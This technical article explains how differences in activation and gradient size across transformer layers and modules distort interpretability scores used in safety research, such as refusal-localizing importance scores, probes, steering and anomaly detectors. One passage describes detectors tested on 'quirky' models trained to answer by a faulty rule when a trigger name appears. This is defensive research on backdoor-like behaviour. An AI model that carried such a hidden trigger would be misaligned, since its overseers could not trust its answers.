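# Scale confounds when comparing safety scores across the layers and modules of a neural network

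## Scores read from inside a language model

A scale confound is a difference between two measurements taken inside a neural network that comes from the units, sizes or counts of the numbers involved rather than from what researchers want to measure. Scale confounds matter for AI safety because much safety research now looks inside language models to find where a refusal forms, where a deceptive answer starts to differ from an honest one, or where the processing of a prompt looks abnormal. A safety score is any number read from inside a model for such a purpose. Researchers usually compute one score per layer or component and compare them. If layer 20 scores higher than layer 5, they may conclude that refusal happens in layer 20. But the numbers in layer 20 may be larger than those in layer 5 for every prompt, whatever its subject, and a score built from them will then tend to be larger too.

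### How a transformer computes

Today's chat assistants run on a type of network called the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, give the standard account of it. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers: 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the same model. Each layer holds two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each block computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, and the running sum is the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the stream halfway through that layer,

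$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the blocks have written so far.

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, and it is the only place where information moves from one token to another. Each head uses three weight matrices to turn the stream into queries, keys and values. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the results into proportions that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and sends the mixture through a fourth matrix back into the stream. An MLP works on one token at a time and computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The first matrix maps the token's vector $h$ to a larger number of units, called neurons, a nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each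 neuron, and the second matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, have a set of MLPs called experts in each layer and send each token through only a few of them. A module is any of these parts of a layer, whether a head, an MLP block, an expert or a single weight matrix.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer or module produces for one token. Its norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. A gradient measures how fast a chosen output, such as the loss (the model's prediction error), changes with each activation or weight.

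Barez and colleagues leave one step out of their equations for simplicity, and most of the trouble with scale turns on it. Before a block reads the stream, a normalization step brings the vector to a standard size. LayerNorm, as Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, define it, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned amounts. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) dropped the subtraction. The resulting step, RMSNorm, only divides by the root mean square of the $d$ entries and multiplies by a learned factor $g_i$:

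$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

With all learned factors at 1, normalization turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.85, 1.13), so the block receives the same input in either case. The stream does not shrink, because the block adds its output to the unnormalized vector. The stream's vector can therefore be much longer at one layer than at another without any block receiving a larger input. According to Kan and colleagues, normalizing before each block has become standard, while a few model families, including OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, normalize each block's output.

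### Five kinds of score

An importance score estimates how strongly a behaviour depends on a single weight or unit. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusal in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. One of their scores, SNIP, multiplies each weight by its gradient:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \left\lvert W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right\rvert.$$

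Here $L$ is the loss on refusals of harmful requests, and the product approximates how much that loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Their other weight score, Wanda, needs no gradient and multiplies the weight's absolute value by the norm of its input activations over many tokens.

An attribution score measures how much one component's output contributes to what the model does on a given input:

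$$s = M(h) - M(\tilde h).$$

$M$ is a number computed from the model's output, such as the gap between the scores of two possible answers. $h$ is the component's activation and $\tilde h$ is a substitute for it. Activation patching takes the substitute from a run on another input, while ablation uses zero or an average. Both need a separate run of the model for every component, which takes a lot of compute when there are many components. Attribution patching estimates the difference each substitution makes to $M$, for all components at once, as the gradient times the change in activation, $\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\cdot(h-\tilde h)$.

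An anomaly score measures how far an activation $x$ lies from the activations on data that researchers trust. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the trusted activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried this and many other detectors on models they had trained to answer correctly when one kind of name appeared in the prompt ("Alice" and similar names) and by a faulty rule when another did ("Bob"). The detectors had to flag the second kind of processing. In the stricter of two settings they could learn only from easy examples of the first kind.

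A probe score is the output of a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the activations of one layer:

$$p = w\cdot h + b.$$

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained one such probe per layer to tell sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from sentences like "She greeted the woman". Researchers can then compare layers by their probes' output, accuracy, or tolerance of random noise.

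A steering effect is the change in some measure of behaviour $B$ after researchers add a vector $v$ to the activations with strength $\alpha$:

$$\Delta B = B(h + \alpha v) - B(h).$$

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) studied a method in which $v$ is the average difference between activations on answers that show a behaviour and activations on answers that show its opposite. $B$ is the probability the model gives to the first kind of answer. The experimenter chooses $\alpha$ and the length of $v$, so a steering effect depends on the strength of the steering as well as on the layer. Raj warns that the same $\alpha$ gives a different steering strength at different layers, because the typical length of the stream changes with depth.

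### Comparing within a layer, across layers, and by adding up

How much any of this matters depends on what researchers do with the score. Suppose that the raw score of component $i$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$s_{\ell,i} = c_\ell\,q_{\ell,i},$$

where $q$ is the quantity of interest and $c_\ell$ is an unknown positive factor that belongs to the layer, such as the typical size of its activations. (A raw score is one that researchers compare across layers with no adjustment for layer or module.)

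Under this assumption, scale does not distort the ranking of components within a layer, because they all share the same $c_\ell$. Wei and colleagues went further and ranked weights only against others in the same matrix row. Because they choose the same top few per cent of every row, their selection cannot show that one layer matters more than another. Differences between layers can appear only in their next step, when they remove the weights that also rank high for general ability.

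A global ranking, which orders all components regardless of layer, is more informative but more vulnerable to differences in scale between layers. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) locate a model's highest-scoring parameters, for instance the top 1%. In dense models, they found many of these in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices of attention. In mixture-of-experts models, they found many in the late-layer experts. Such findings require $c_\ell$ to be equal across layers, or close enough that the differences do not determine which parameters are selected. Qi and colleagues criticize earlier scores on related grounds. Using the raw gradient amounts to assuming that every weight would vary by the same amount, and using SNIP amounts to assuming that weights vary in proportion to their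 size. They argue that neither accounts for the different distributions of weights across modules and layers. Their own score multiplies the gradient by a standard deviation instead.

The remaining use is to add scores from several layers into one, typically to decide whether a prompt is suspicious. Johnston and colleagues report results for both single layers and scores aggregated across layers. In a plain sum, a layer whose $c_\ell$ is ten times larger gets ten times the weight. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) avoids this by joining the probe outputs of all layers into a single vector and taking its Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures each entry in units of its own spread, so a layer doesn't get more weight because its probe outputs are ten times larger.

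Ranking layers by score and adding scores across layers are sensitive to different changes in the scores. A constant added to all of one layer's scores can distort a ranking of layers, but it cancels when researchers compare the sums of two prompts. Squaring every score preserves any ranking of positive scores, but it can change which prompt has the larger sum. If one prompt scores 3 in each of two layers and another scores 5 and 0, the first has the larger sum before squaring (6 against 5) and the second has the larger sum after (25 against 18).

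### Two layers with the same signal

An invented example shows how the formulas can give different results. In layer A, the activation along one direction averages 0.1 on harmless prompts and 0.3 on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. In layer B, every figure is ten times larger, so the averages are 1 and 3 and the standard deviation is 1. The components that read layer B first divide its activation by ten, much as a normalization step would, so the two layers carry the same signal and have the same effect on the output. Let $M$ measure the model's tendency to refuse, and suppose it rises by 1 for every increase of 0.1 in layer A's activation or 1 in layer B's.

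| Score | Layer A | Layer B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between harmful and harmless averages | 0.2 | 2 | B |
| Gradient of $M$ | 10 | 1 | A |
| Gradient times distance | 2 | 2 | tie |
| z-score of the average harmful prompt | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Accuracy of a probe | 84% | 84% | tie |
| Accuracy of the same probe after adding noise of standard deviation 0.3 | 62% | 83% | B |
| Change in $M$ after steering by 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | A |

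(A z-score is a score minus a reference mean, divided by a reference standard deviation; the reference here is the harmless prompts. The accuracies assume bell-shaped distributions and a cut-off halfway between the averages.)

Every score proportional to activation size ranks layer B first because its activations are ten times larger, although the layers do not differ in anything a safety researcher cares about. The gradient understates layer B, because an output that depends on a tenth of the activation changes a tenth as fast. Steering with a fixed strength also understates it. Multiplying the activation difference by the gradient cancels the two errors, but only because the component that reads layer B divides its activations by exactly ten.

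The effect in the noise row also appears in a real model. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much noise each layer's probe could take in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, before accuracy fell below 60%. At the last training checkpoint studied, late layers took about seven times as much noise as early ones. Much of that gap came from scale rather than from how robustly the model represents moral language. Activations in late layers were roughly eight times larger, and the ratio fell to about two once every layer had the same scale. Reblitz-Richardson thinks even the remaining factor of two may not be robustness, since layers also differ in the shape of their spread, which a single rescaling cannot equalize.

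A layer with more entries can have a larger norm even when the individual entries are the same size. A layer with 1,000 entries all equal to 1 has a norm of about 32, and a layer with 4,000 such entries has a norm of about 63. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of entries gives the root mean square, which is 1 for both layers. For a score built from activations and gradients, *Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this division can change the ranking of candidates when their widths differ.

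### When size is part of the answer

Removing vector length from every score would sometimes discard real differences. Suppose two heads in the same layer write vectors of length 5 and 0.5 into the residual stream. Both vectors go into the same sum, and the next normalization step divides the whole sum by one number, so the first head's contribution is still ten times as long as the second's when the next block reads it. Rescaling each head's output to length 1 before comparing them would discard that difference. A contribution's effect on the next block depends on its length relative to the rest of the stream, so a vector of length 5 alters a stream of length 10 much more than a stream of length 100.

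The norm of the whole stream is a better candidate for removal. *Selective Steering* (2026) found that norms in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba, differ strongly between layers, but that harmful and harmless prompts have similar norms at any given layer. At least in that model, the norm depends mainly on the layer and hardly on whether the prompt is harmful. Layers with large activations may still contribute more to refusal, but the size of the activations is poor evidence of this, and establishing it requires ablation or some other test of the model's behaviour.

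The raw number is also the right measure for some questions. Even across layers, Reblitz-Richardson keeps the unscaled noise figure for one purpose, to measure the absolute size of the disturbance a layer can take before the probe fails. That may well matter to someone who wants to know whether further training or a deliberate attack will disrupt a particular layer.

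## Why activation and gradient sizes differ between layers and modules

### Growth of the residual stream

Measurements published in 2023, on dozens of prompts, show that the norm of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, grows by about 4.5% per layer. The rate is steady from about layer 5 to layer 41, so the norm increases almost fivefold over that range. As a result, what an earlier block wrote becomes a smaller share of the stream. If a block writes a vector with 5% of the stream's norm, the same vector has only about 1.3% of the stream's norm thirty layers later, even if no later block acts on it.

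Addition alone would produce some growth. If a block adds $u$ to the stream $h$, then

$$\lVert h+u\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\,h\cdot u + \lVert u\rVert^2.$$

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that adding a block's output $u$ to the residual stream $h$ makes the stream longer whenever $u$ points partly along $h$ or at right angles to it. Only updates that consistently point against the stream would keep it short, and in a space with thousands of dimensions that rarely happens by chance. But this doesn't explain why the stream grows by a constant percentage per layer. If every block wrote a vector of the same length at right angles to the stream, percentage growth would slow with depth. To sustain 4.5% growth per layer, right-angled updates would have to be about 30% as long as the stream at every depth. The actual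 outputs in GPT-2 XL are shorter than that, but the stream still grows this fast because they point partly along it. Even so, later blocks have to write longer vectors than earlier ones to sustain the same percentage growth.

Attention and MLP blocks produce larger outputs at later layers, and much of this growth comes from their weights. In the attention blocks, the product of each head's value and output matrices grows with depth at about the same rate as the block's output on real text. When the MLPs were fed random vectors of a standard size, their outputs still grew at the usual rate between layers 30 and 43, even though nothing in the inputs depended on the layer. The MLP evidence is incomplete, because random inputs produce much larger outputs than real ones and none of the individual MLP weight matrices grows at the expected rate.

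It is less clear why training makes the norm of the residual stream grow with depth. The favoured explanation is that a model can overwrite old features more easily than it can cancel them. To cancel a vector $v$, a later block would have to write exactly $-v$, but the block receives the stream only after normalization, which removes information about the length of $v$. Writing each new feature slightly larger doesn't require that information. It does require larger weights or gains, which weight decay (a training rule that steadily shrinks weights) opposes. Models trained with weight decay show similar growth anyway, perhaps because developers often exempt the normalization gains from it. In a few models, the norm falls over part of the network, so cancelling can't be impossible.

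Activation norms also grow with depth in newer models, at varying rates. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving is Often Sudden*, ran one input through a 28-layer vision-language model and found that the norm rose from 47 at the first layer to 371 at the last, or about 8% per layer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth per layer of 11% for GPT-2 small, 8% for Gemma-2-2B and 33% for Qwen3-8B-Base, each over a limited range of layers. Total growth over the Qwen range was only 4.4-fold, so the 33% rate can't have lasted much more than five layers and is a poor guide to growth across the whole model.

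Activation norms differ much less between prompts than between layers. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the norm at the last token of TruthfulQA questions in four models. Within a layer, the standard deviation across questions was between 2.5% and 7.3% of the mean, so moving up one or two layers can change the norm more than switching to a different question does.

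### Architectures with other growth patterns

The original transformer normalized the residual stream itself after every addition, which is called post-norm. *SiameseNorm* (2026) explains that this keeps the stream's size regulated throughout the network. Pre-norm models, which are now standard, normalize only the input to each block, so the stream can grow. Kan and colleagues cite observations of exponential growth in such models.

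Some models, such as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, normalize each block's output, so the length of each update depends on a learned gain instead of the size of the block's weight matrices. Kan and colleagues report more regular sizes in such models. But the gains can become large, and Figliolia and Millidge argue that the residual stream can then still grow quickly. Reblitz-Richardson found the roughly eightfold difference between early and late layers in an OLMo 2 model.

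Some recent designs drop the plain running sum. Kimi K3, a 93-layer model from the Chinese company Moonshot, divides its layers into eight groups. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), it computes a block's input as a learned weighted combination of at most nine earlier results, including the original token vector. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes this method as keeping activation sizes bounded. The design proposed in *LayerRoPE* instead shrinks what blocks read and amplifies what they write. A 1.3-billion-parameter model built this way had a stream with 4 to 100 times the usual variance and trained better than the standard design, so future models won't necessarily have flatter norms.

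### Gradients through a normalization step

Although the size of the stream barely affects what the next block computes, it does affect gradients. Let $F(h)$ be a number that depends on the stream $h$ only through one RMSNorm step. Ignoring the small constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero, RMSNorm gives the same output for $h$ and $ch$ for any positive $c$, so

$$F(ch) = F(h).$$

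Differentiating both sides with respect to $h$ gives

$$\nabla F(ch) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla F(h),$$

so a stream twice as long, pointing the same way, has a gradient half as large. Differentiating with respect to $c$ instead, and then setting $c=1$, gives

$$h\cdot\nabla F(h) = 0.$$

The gradient is perpendicular to $h$, because a small step along $h$ changes only its length and $F$ doesn't depend on the length. Some attribution scores take the dot product of the whole stream vector and its gradient, which is therefore exactly zero for this path.

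The full formula shows where the gains enter. Write $p$ for the gradient of $F$ with respect to the output of the RMSNorm step, $g$ for the vector of learned gains, $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication and $d$ for the number of entries. Then

$$\nabla_h F = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(I-\frac{hh^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)(g\odot p).$$

In the backward pass, RMS normalization multiplies each entry of the incoming gradient $p$ by its gain, removes the component along $h$, and divides by the root mean square of $h$. With gains of 1 and $p=(1,0)$, the stream vector (3, 4) receives a gradient of about (0.18, −0.14), while (30, 40) receives about (0.018, −0.014).

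Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, prove that the step can multiply the length of a gradient by at most the largest gain divided by the root mean square. In models with 0.1 and 1 billion parameters, they find that the step shrinks gradients most at the tokens with the largest activations, as predicted.

Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 models from nine families and found that the normalization gains tend to grow from early to late layers, most clearly in the normalization step before the MLP. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the gain entries follow nearly the same rising curve. Larger gains partly offset the reduction in gradient caused by a longer residual stream vector. If the vector is eight times longer at a late layer but the gains there are four times larger, the gradient through the step falls only by half.

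All this holds for a single read of the stream, but the combined output of the rest of the network does depend on the length of $h$. The skip connection (the path that carries the stream past each block unchanged) preserves that length, while the block adds an output that doesn't scale with it. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a block adds (0, 5). The sum points 27 degrees away from the original direction. If the stream were (20, 0), the block would receive the same normalized input and add the same (0, 5), but the sum would point only 14 degrees away, so the next block would receive a different input. Exact invariance returns only after the last block, where nothing but a final normalization step reads the stream.

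The skip connection has its own term in the gradient. In the notation of the previous section, with $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the RMSNorm step before attention and $y$ for that step's output,

$$\nabla_{h_{\ell-1}}L = \nabla_{h'_\ell}L + J^\top\,\nabla_{y}L.$$

The first term passes through the skip connection at full size, regardless of the stream's norm. Chen and colleagues found that this keeps the stream's gradient fairly stable. In most layers, the gradient's norm barely changed across the attention block, even at tokens where the gradient at the block's normalized input was far larger. So two researchers who both report "the gradient at layer 12" can get very different numbers if one measures it at the stream and the other at the normalized input.

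### Gradient size by depth

Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LAARA*, derive a rule for how gradient size changes with depth. They assume that the slope of the nonlinearity never exceeds $\beta$ and that no weight matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor $\gamma$. Each step backwards then multiplies the gradient's length by at most $\beta\gamma$, so if $\beta\gamma\le 1$, earlier layers can't have larger gradients than later ones.

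Their proof leaves out the skip connection. In the proof, a layer's matrix of derivatives is $\mathrm{diag}(\phi')\,W$, where $\phi'$ holds the slopes and $W$ the weights. With a skip connection, the matrix would be $I+\mathrm{diag}(\phi')\,W$ and the bound would become $1+\beta\gamma$, which allows gradients to grow as they propagate backward. The proof therefore doesn't settle the question for transformers.

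Their measurements do show the pattern, at least in DeBERTa-v3, a 12-layer text classifier. They fine-tuned it by training small matrices added to its frozen weights (a method called LoRA). The gradients of these matrices grew with depth, steadily for one of the two kinds and less regularly for the other. The sum of squared gradients was almost a hundred times larger in the last layer than in the first.

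The placement of normalization is a likely reason. DeBERTa-v3, like the older BERT, is a post-norm model. *Mix-LN* (2024) shows that in such models the gradient passes through a normalization step on the main path at every layer, and each step divides it by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the vector being normalized. During training $\sigma$ rises above 1, and the divisions accumulate:

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{\sigma_\ell}.$$

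With $\sigma=1.2$ at each of 24 steps, for example, this factor is about 0.013.

Pre-norm models have no such step on the main path, and they can show the reverse. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) reports that their gradients are disproportionately large in shallow layers and shrink progressively with depth. The formulas above make this plausible. The stream has a smaller norm in an early layer, so each read passes back a larger gradient, and more later blocks read what the layer writes.

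Extreme activations can disrupt either pattern. *Peri-LN* (2025) analyses how a very large activation affects the gradient of the final layer's weights. The gradient explodes in a pre-norm model, vanishes in a post-norm one, and regulates itself in a model that normalizes both the inputs and the outputs of its blocks. Comparing gradients across layers requires measuring how they vary with depth in the specific model, because knowing that it is a transformer isn't enough to predict whether they grow or shrink.

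### Massive activations

Some activations are far larger than steady growth can explain. These massive activations are single coordinates of the residual stream whose values are hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical, and they occur mostly at the first token of the prompt. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first identifying such extreme coordinates, in GPT-2 in 2021.

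Shi and colleagues traced massive activations in Qwen3-4B to a single layer. Before layer 7, the first token's activations are about as large as those of other tokens. In layer 7, the normalization step before the MLP has large gains on the coordinates where the first token is already strong. The MLP then amplifies the result, making the first token's activations hundreds of times larger than those of other tokens. The skip connection carries them through the middle layers, where their norm stays almost constant. Shi and colleagues found a layer of this kind in other model families too.

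The reason why training produces massive activations seems to lie in the backward pass. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no earlier token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. It usually goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Let $a_{ts}$ be the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$, $v_s$ the value vector of token $s$, and $o_t$ the mixture of values that the head computes for token $t$. Then

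$$\nabla_{v_s}L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,\nabla_{o_t}L.$$

A token that many later tokens attend to therefore receives gradient from all of them. Chen and colleagues measured this gradient at the normalized input of attention in six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. By the inverse relation derived above, a very long vector at the first token shrinks this gradient before it reaches the residual stream. Chen and colleagues propose that this is why massive activations develop. To test this, they trained models with weakened gradients on the value path. The attention sinks remained, but the massive activations shrank substantially. The same happened when the change affected only the backward pass, which is fairly strong evidence that gradients are the cause.

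McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, add that the inverse relation between gradient norm and activation size depends on the token's total activation size, not on any one coordinate. When they removed large coordinates one at a time, the product of gradient norm and root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. This is a narrow test, since removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%. They also continued training a small model with and without weight decay. Typical activations shrank with weight decay and kept growing without it, so activation size depends partly on this training setting and not only on what the model represents.

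Chance largely determines which coordinates become massive. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m, an open research model, that differed only in random seed. No two runs shared any of their three largest coordinates at the sink token.

A few such coordinates can determine the norm of the whole vector. In Pythia-410m, the top three of 1,024 coordinates accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared norm at an early checkpoint and 99% at the end of training, when the other 1,021 had almost no effect on the norm.

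Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, suffers in the same way. Take two vectors with 1,000 entries of 1 or −1 each, arranged so that their cosine similarity is 0. Now give both vectors one more entry of 100. The similarity becomes

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+1000}\approx 0.91,$$

although the two vectors have nothing else in common. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for quite different inputs once the massive activations have formed. A high similarity between a harmful and a harmless prompt at that token would be no evidence that the model processes them alike.

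Averaging over tokens doesn't remove the effect. If 99 tokens have a norm of 50 and the first token has a norm of 5,000, the average is about 100. A plot of average norm by layer would then show a doubling at the layer where the massive activation appears, even though the other 99 tokens had not changed.

### Differences between modules

Modules within one layer also differ in size, partly because their weight matrices have different shapes. MiMo-7B, a language model that Liao and colleagues used, has vectors of 4,096 entries and 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads. Its query matrix therefore has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million, while the key and value matrices have 4,096 × 1,024, about 4.2 million each. Even if the scores of individual weights had exactly the same distribution in all three matrices, a global top 1% would contain four times as many query weights as key weights.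 The sum of the scores would also be four times as large for the query matrix as for the key matrix, and the square root of the sum of squares would be twice as large. Of these measures, only the average score per weight would be the same for all three matrices.

Sharing a module can make its gradient larger. Each key-value head in MiMo-7B serves four query heads, so it receives the sum of four gradients. Routing can make gradients smaller in a mixture-of-experts model, since an expert that processes 5% of the tokens accumulates gradient from only those tokens.

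Even matrices of the same shape can have gradients of different sizes. For a single token, as Tripathi and colleagues show, the gradient of a weight matrix $W$ with input $x$ and output $z=Wx$ has the norm

$$\lVert\nabla_W L\rVert_F=\lVert\nabla_z L\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert,$$

where the subscript $F$ marks the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In a pre-norm model, the query, key and value matrices all read the normalized stream. The second matrix of an MLP reads the activations of its neurons, which no normalization step has brought to a standard size. Its gradient can be larger just because its input is.

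The query, key and value matrices share an input, but their outputs receive different gradients. In the 1-billion-parameter model of Chen and colleagues, the gradients of keys and values peaked sharply at the first token, with a higher peak for values. The gradients of queries were much flatter across tokens, and were exactly zero at the first token because that token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever its query is. Tripathi and colleagues found that squared gradients differed enough between query and value matrices for one type of matrix to dominate a shared ranking.

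Attention and MLP blocks also differ in how much they write into the stream. An attention head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and the average of unrelated vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves. If a head attends evenly to 100 tokens with orthogonal value vectors of equal length, the average is a tenth as long as each vector. The same head writes a much longer vector when it attends to a single token. An MLP doesn't average over tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs of both kinds of block grow along with the stream for most of the network, but the growth of the attention outputs seems to fall off around layer 30.

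An experiment by Liao and colleagues suggests that these differences in output size are part of how the model works. They halved the outputs of blocks in Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, and tested it on 300 questions about images. Halving only the attention outputs reduced accuracy from 82% to 64%, and halving only the MLP outputs reduced it to 56%. Halving both, which leaves the proportions between blocks roughly unchanged, raised accuracy slightly, to 84%. Halving all outputs in only the early, middle or late layers reduced accuracy by between 5 and 13 percentage points. Changing the overall size of the outputs apparently harms accuracy much less than changing their relative sizes.

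## When a ranking across layers means something

A score meant to describe what a model does can be tested by changing the model's weights in a way that leaves its output on every input the same. The score should not change. Suppose a researcher ranks all of a model's attention heads by some score and concludes that the top three are mainly responsible for refusing harmful requests. Someone else then rewrites the weights without changing any output. If every head still contributes what it did before, the top three should be the same heads. If they aren't, the score depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights the model happens to use.

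### Rescaling pairs of matrices

The simplest such rewriting is a function-preserving rescaling, which changes the size of numbers inside the model but none of its outputs. An attention head compares two tokens by multiplying a query with a key. If $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the normalized stream vectors of the two tokens,

$$q_t\cdot k_s = (W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s) = x_t^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s .$$

The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ matter only through their product. Multiplying one by a positive number $c$ and dividing the other by $c$ leaves the product alone:

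$$(cW_Q)^\top(c^{-1}W_K)=W_Q^\top W_K .$$

The queries become $c$ times longer and the keys $c$ times shorter, but every attention weight stays the same. (Where the model has query and key biases, they need the same factors.)

The gradients move the other way. Write $W'_Q=cW_Q$ and $W'_K=W_K/c$ for the new matrices. The loss of the rewritten model is $L(W'_Q/c,\;cW'_K)$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_{W'_Q}L=\frac1c\,\nabla_{W_Q}L,\qquad \nabla_{W'_K}L=c\,\nabla_{W_K}L .$$

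With $c=4$, the query weights are four times as large, so adding 0.01 to one of them is a quarter as large a relative change and changes the loss a quarter as much.

The value and output matrices form a second pair. A head adds $\sum_s a_{ts}\,W_O W_V x_s$ to the stream, where $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight, so multiplying $W_V$ by $c$ and dividing $W_O$ by $c$ changes the length of the value vectors but not what the head writes. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists two more exact cases. One is an MLP with the ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative numbers to zero, so doubling its input doubles its output. The other is SwiGLU, the MLP design of Llama-style models, in which two matrices read the stream and only one of the results passes through a nonlinearity. Multiplying the matrix whose result skips the nonlinearity by $c$ and dividing the matrix that writes back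 to the stream by $c$ leaves the MLP's output unchanged. MLPs with the smooth GELU nonlinearity have no such exact rescaling, because doubling GELU's input doesn't exactly double its output.

Suppose head A has query and key gradients of norm 1 each, and head B has gradients of norm 2 each. Take the joint score to be the square root of the sum of squares, which is 1.41 for A and 2.83 for B. Now rescale A with $c=4$. Its query gradient falls to 0.25, its key gradient rises to 4, and its joint score becomes

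$$\sqrt{0.25^2+4^2}\approx 4.01 .$$

Head A now ranks above head B, although both attend to the same tokens and write the same vectors as before.

The same problem can arise between two heads in one layer, because each head can have its own $c$. Rankings within a layer looked safe earlier because the discussion used one unknown factor per layer. For raw gradients, a per-layer quota (selecting the same share of heads in every layer) therefore doesn't solve the problem.

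### Any ranking from the same model

The example generalizes. If a head's query and key gradients have norms $g_Q$ and $g_K$, its joint score after rescaling is

$$S(c)=\sqrt{\frac{g_Q^2}{c^2}+c^2g_K^2}\;\ge\;\sqrt{2\,g_Q\,g_K}.$$

The score reaches its minimum when the two terms are equal and grows without limit as $c$ gets very large or very small, so a suitable $c$ can give the head any score above its minimum. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, uses this to prove that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads. Kim picks target scores above every head's minimum, in the desired order, and solves for each head's $c$. In the example, the minima are the original scores of 1.41 and 2.83, so targets of 3 and 4 would work in either order.

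The theorem requires a differentiable loss, nonzero gradients for both matrices of every head, and heads that can be rescaled exactly and independently. Query heads that share a key-value head cannot be rescaled independently, because they all need the same factor. In that case, the theorem covers rankings of groups of query heads, not of individual ones.

Kim applied the construction to DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and reversed the ranking of the 12 heads in one layer. The factors were moderate, ranging from 0.16 to 4.5. No prediction changed, and the output scores moved by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error.

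A broader test covered 66 combinations of a layer and a matrix pair in DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all fine-tuned for tasks such as judging sentiment or recognizing paraphrases. In each, Kim rescaled the twelve heads by factors from 0.125 to 10, confirmed that the predictions had not changed, and compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after rescaling. The median overlap was 1/3, or one shared head. Two random picks of three heads out of twelve share 0.75 heads on average, so the typical result was hardly better than chance. The median was also 1/3 for GPT-2 medium and large, and 1/2 for the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama.

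Rescaling can change the outcome when someone acts on the ranking. Kim rescaled heads in every layer of a classifier at once, ranked all 144 heads together, and removed the 22 with the smallest gradients. The largest difference in 14 such tests was in an ELECTRA model that judged sentiment with 95.2% accuracy. Its accuracy was 50.92%, about chance, after pruning by the ranking from the original weights, and 94.84% after pruning by the ranking from the rescaled weights. The two selections shared 18 of their 22 heads, but the first removed every head in the last layer and the second left two of them, which probably explains the difference.

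Rescaling does not reliably improve rankings, even though the untouched model gave the disastrous ranking here. In a test on one layer of GPT-2 medium, the original ranking did better. Removing its three lowest-ranked heads raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 46.75 to 46.92, while removing the three ranked lowest after rescaling raised it to 50.09. Neither way of writing the weights is the right one, so a good result from either is partly luck.

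### How unbalanced are ordinary models?

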